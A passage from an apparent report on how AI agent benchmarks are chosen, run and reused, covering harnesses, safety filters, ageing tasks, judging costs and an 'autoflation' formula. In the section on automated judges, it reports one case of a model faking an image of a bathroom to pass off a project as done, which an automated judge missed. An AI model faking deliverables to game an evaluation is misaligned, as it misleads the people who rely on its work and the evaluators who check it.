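| Automating a job | Human-machine system, or one agent on whole pieces of work | The product an employer would use, including set-up and checking | What the employer would pay | Treating completed tasks as replaced workers |
| Releasing a model | One agent, and people with AI where harm depends on human work | Strongest harness available without safeguards, then the released product | What a determined misuser could spend | Treating a failed attempt as proof of safety |
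| Forecasting | The level that the forecast concerns | The same configuration, or the same rule for choosing one | Constant, or set by a constant rule | Mistaking a change in the test for progress |
| Writing a law | Models and AI systems separately | The model or product that each company controls | Training compute for models, normal use for products | Holding one company's test as evidence about another's product |
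| Understanding learning | One agent | A minimal interface, with features added one at a time | Equal between conditions, counted in actions as well as compute | Mistaking the limits of the interface for limits of the model |

### When people reuse the numbers

Choosing a level to fit the purpose assumes that people will keep using the result for that purpose. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* presents the first Remote Labor Index result as showing that AI agents fail at 97% of real remote work tasks. But the projects covered only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, and the score counts a nearly finished project as a complete failure. Now that the best score is 41.3%, it is tempting to make the opposite mistake and conclude that AI can do 41% of all remote work, which Welingelichte Kringen warns against.

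A benchmark's own creators can encourage its reuse. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* presents the index alongside more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. The index measures how agents performed in a test, while the job cuts are company decisions with self-reported reasons. Connecting them requires evidence that the companies gave the tasks from those jobs to AI.

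Zhang, Xu and colleagues make a similar point about agent benchmarks. Readers use the same score to compare models, track the field's progress and decide which agent to deploy. Only the last use is well defined, because the benchmark tests a complete agent. The other two require researchers to separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

Reusing a measure can still be reasonable if someone has checked how it relates to the outcome of interest. Mishra and colleagues summarise a talk by the economist Susan Athey, who argued that short-term measures are extremely useful when they predict long-term outcomes that would take researchers too long to observe. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's economists have linked benchmark gains to faster growth in business use of the company's models. If that link holds, a benchmark could help predict business use, but the same evidence wouldn't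 justify a forecast of job losses.

### When purposes conflict

A test that suits one purpose may not suit another. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that anyone tracking the most advanced models should test them where they will have the most impact, such as in chip design and cybersecurity. They think it is a mistake to choose subjects by their share of the economy, which was GDPval's starting point. Their choice is sensible for that purpose, but it leaves out government, property and insurance, so it would serve a study of employment badly.

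Whether to test a model with its safety filters on also depends on the purpose. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026), a Turkish news article, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 led GDPx with 12%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. When the testers left out three subjects in which safety filters blocked some work, Astra came first. A customer needs results with the filters on, because the filters are part of the product, while someone assessing a model's danger needs results with them off.

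Forecasters and employers also want different things from an ageing benchmark. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of GDPval's public tasks assume a date that has now passed. One is to analyse the energy market for the first half of 2025, which is easier with hindsight. Replacing such tasks would make the benchmark more relevant to current work but would interrupt the series of comparable scores that forecasters need.

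### Reporting several labelled results

Testers can respond to these conflicts by publishing several results and labelling the conditions for each, as ARC Prize does with its two harnesses. Testing Astra in twelve combinations of harness and effort cost about $358,500. Testing only maximum effort in both harnesses would have cost about $43,400 and shown that the harness mattered, but not how differently effort affects the score in each one.

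Human judging can make a full grid impractical. For GDPval's public set, Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model, and a comparison took more than an hour on average. Testing five models in four harnesses this way would take about 40,000 hours, or roughly 20 years of full-time work for one person.

Automated judges are cheaper than human evaluators but can't yet fully replace them. The Center for AI Safety calibrated an automated judge on earlier models, then found that it gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and a judge had to open the 3D model to notice. The automated judge still ranked the models almost correctly, so it may be good enough for choosing between models but not for estimating how much work they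 can do.

Labels also work only if readers and companies preserve them. OpenAI's launch table for Astra lists Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 beside the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Astra's score came from a harness with OpenAI's own settings, while the other two came from ARC Prize's official harness. A footnote discloses Astra's settings, but the table omits Astra's much lower score in the Standard harness, which would have been the closer comparison.

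Testers can limit the expense by giving priority to conditions they can't change after the test, since they can recalculate weights and comparisons from existing results. For example, Grok 4 ranked above GPT-5 on the Remote Labor Index at launch by share of projects completed (2.1% compared with 1.7%), but below it by the value of those projects ($858 compared with $1,180). Grok 4 completed only five projects and GPT-5 only four, so neither ranking is secure.

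Mazeika and colleagues also used the same runs to measure many systems together. They call this measure "autoflation", the percentage by which AI lowers the cost of all the projects:

autoflation = 1 − Σ min(human cost, cheapest successful AI cost) / Σ human cost

Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for one project and $800 for another, and one AI agent completes the first for $5 but no agent completes the second. The total cost falls from $1,000 to $805, so autoflation is 19.5%, even though AI completed half the projects. This calculation needs no further tests, whereas evaluating a new harness, a larger budget or a different group of users requires new runs.
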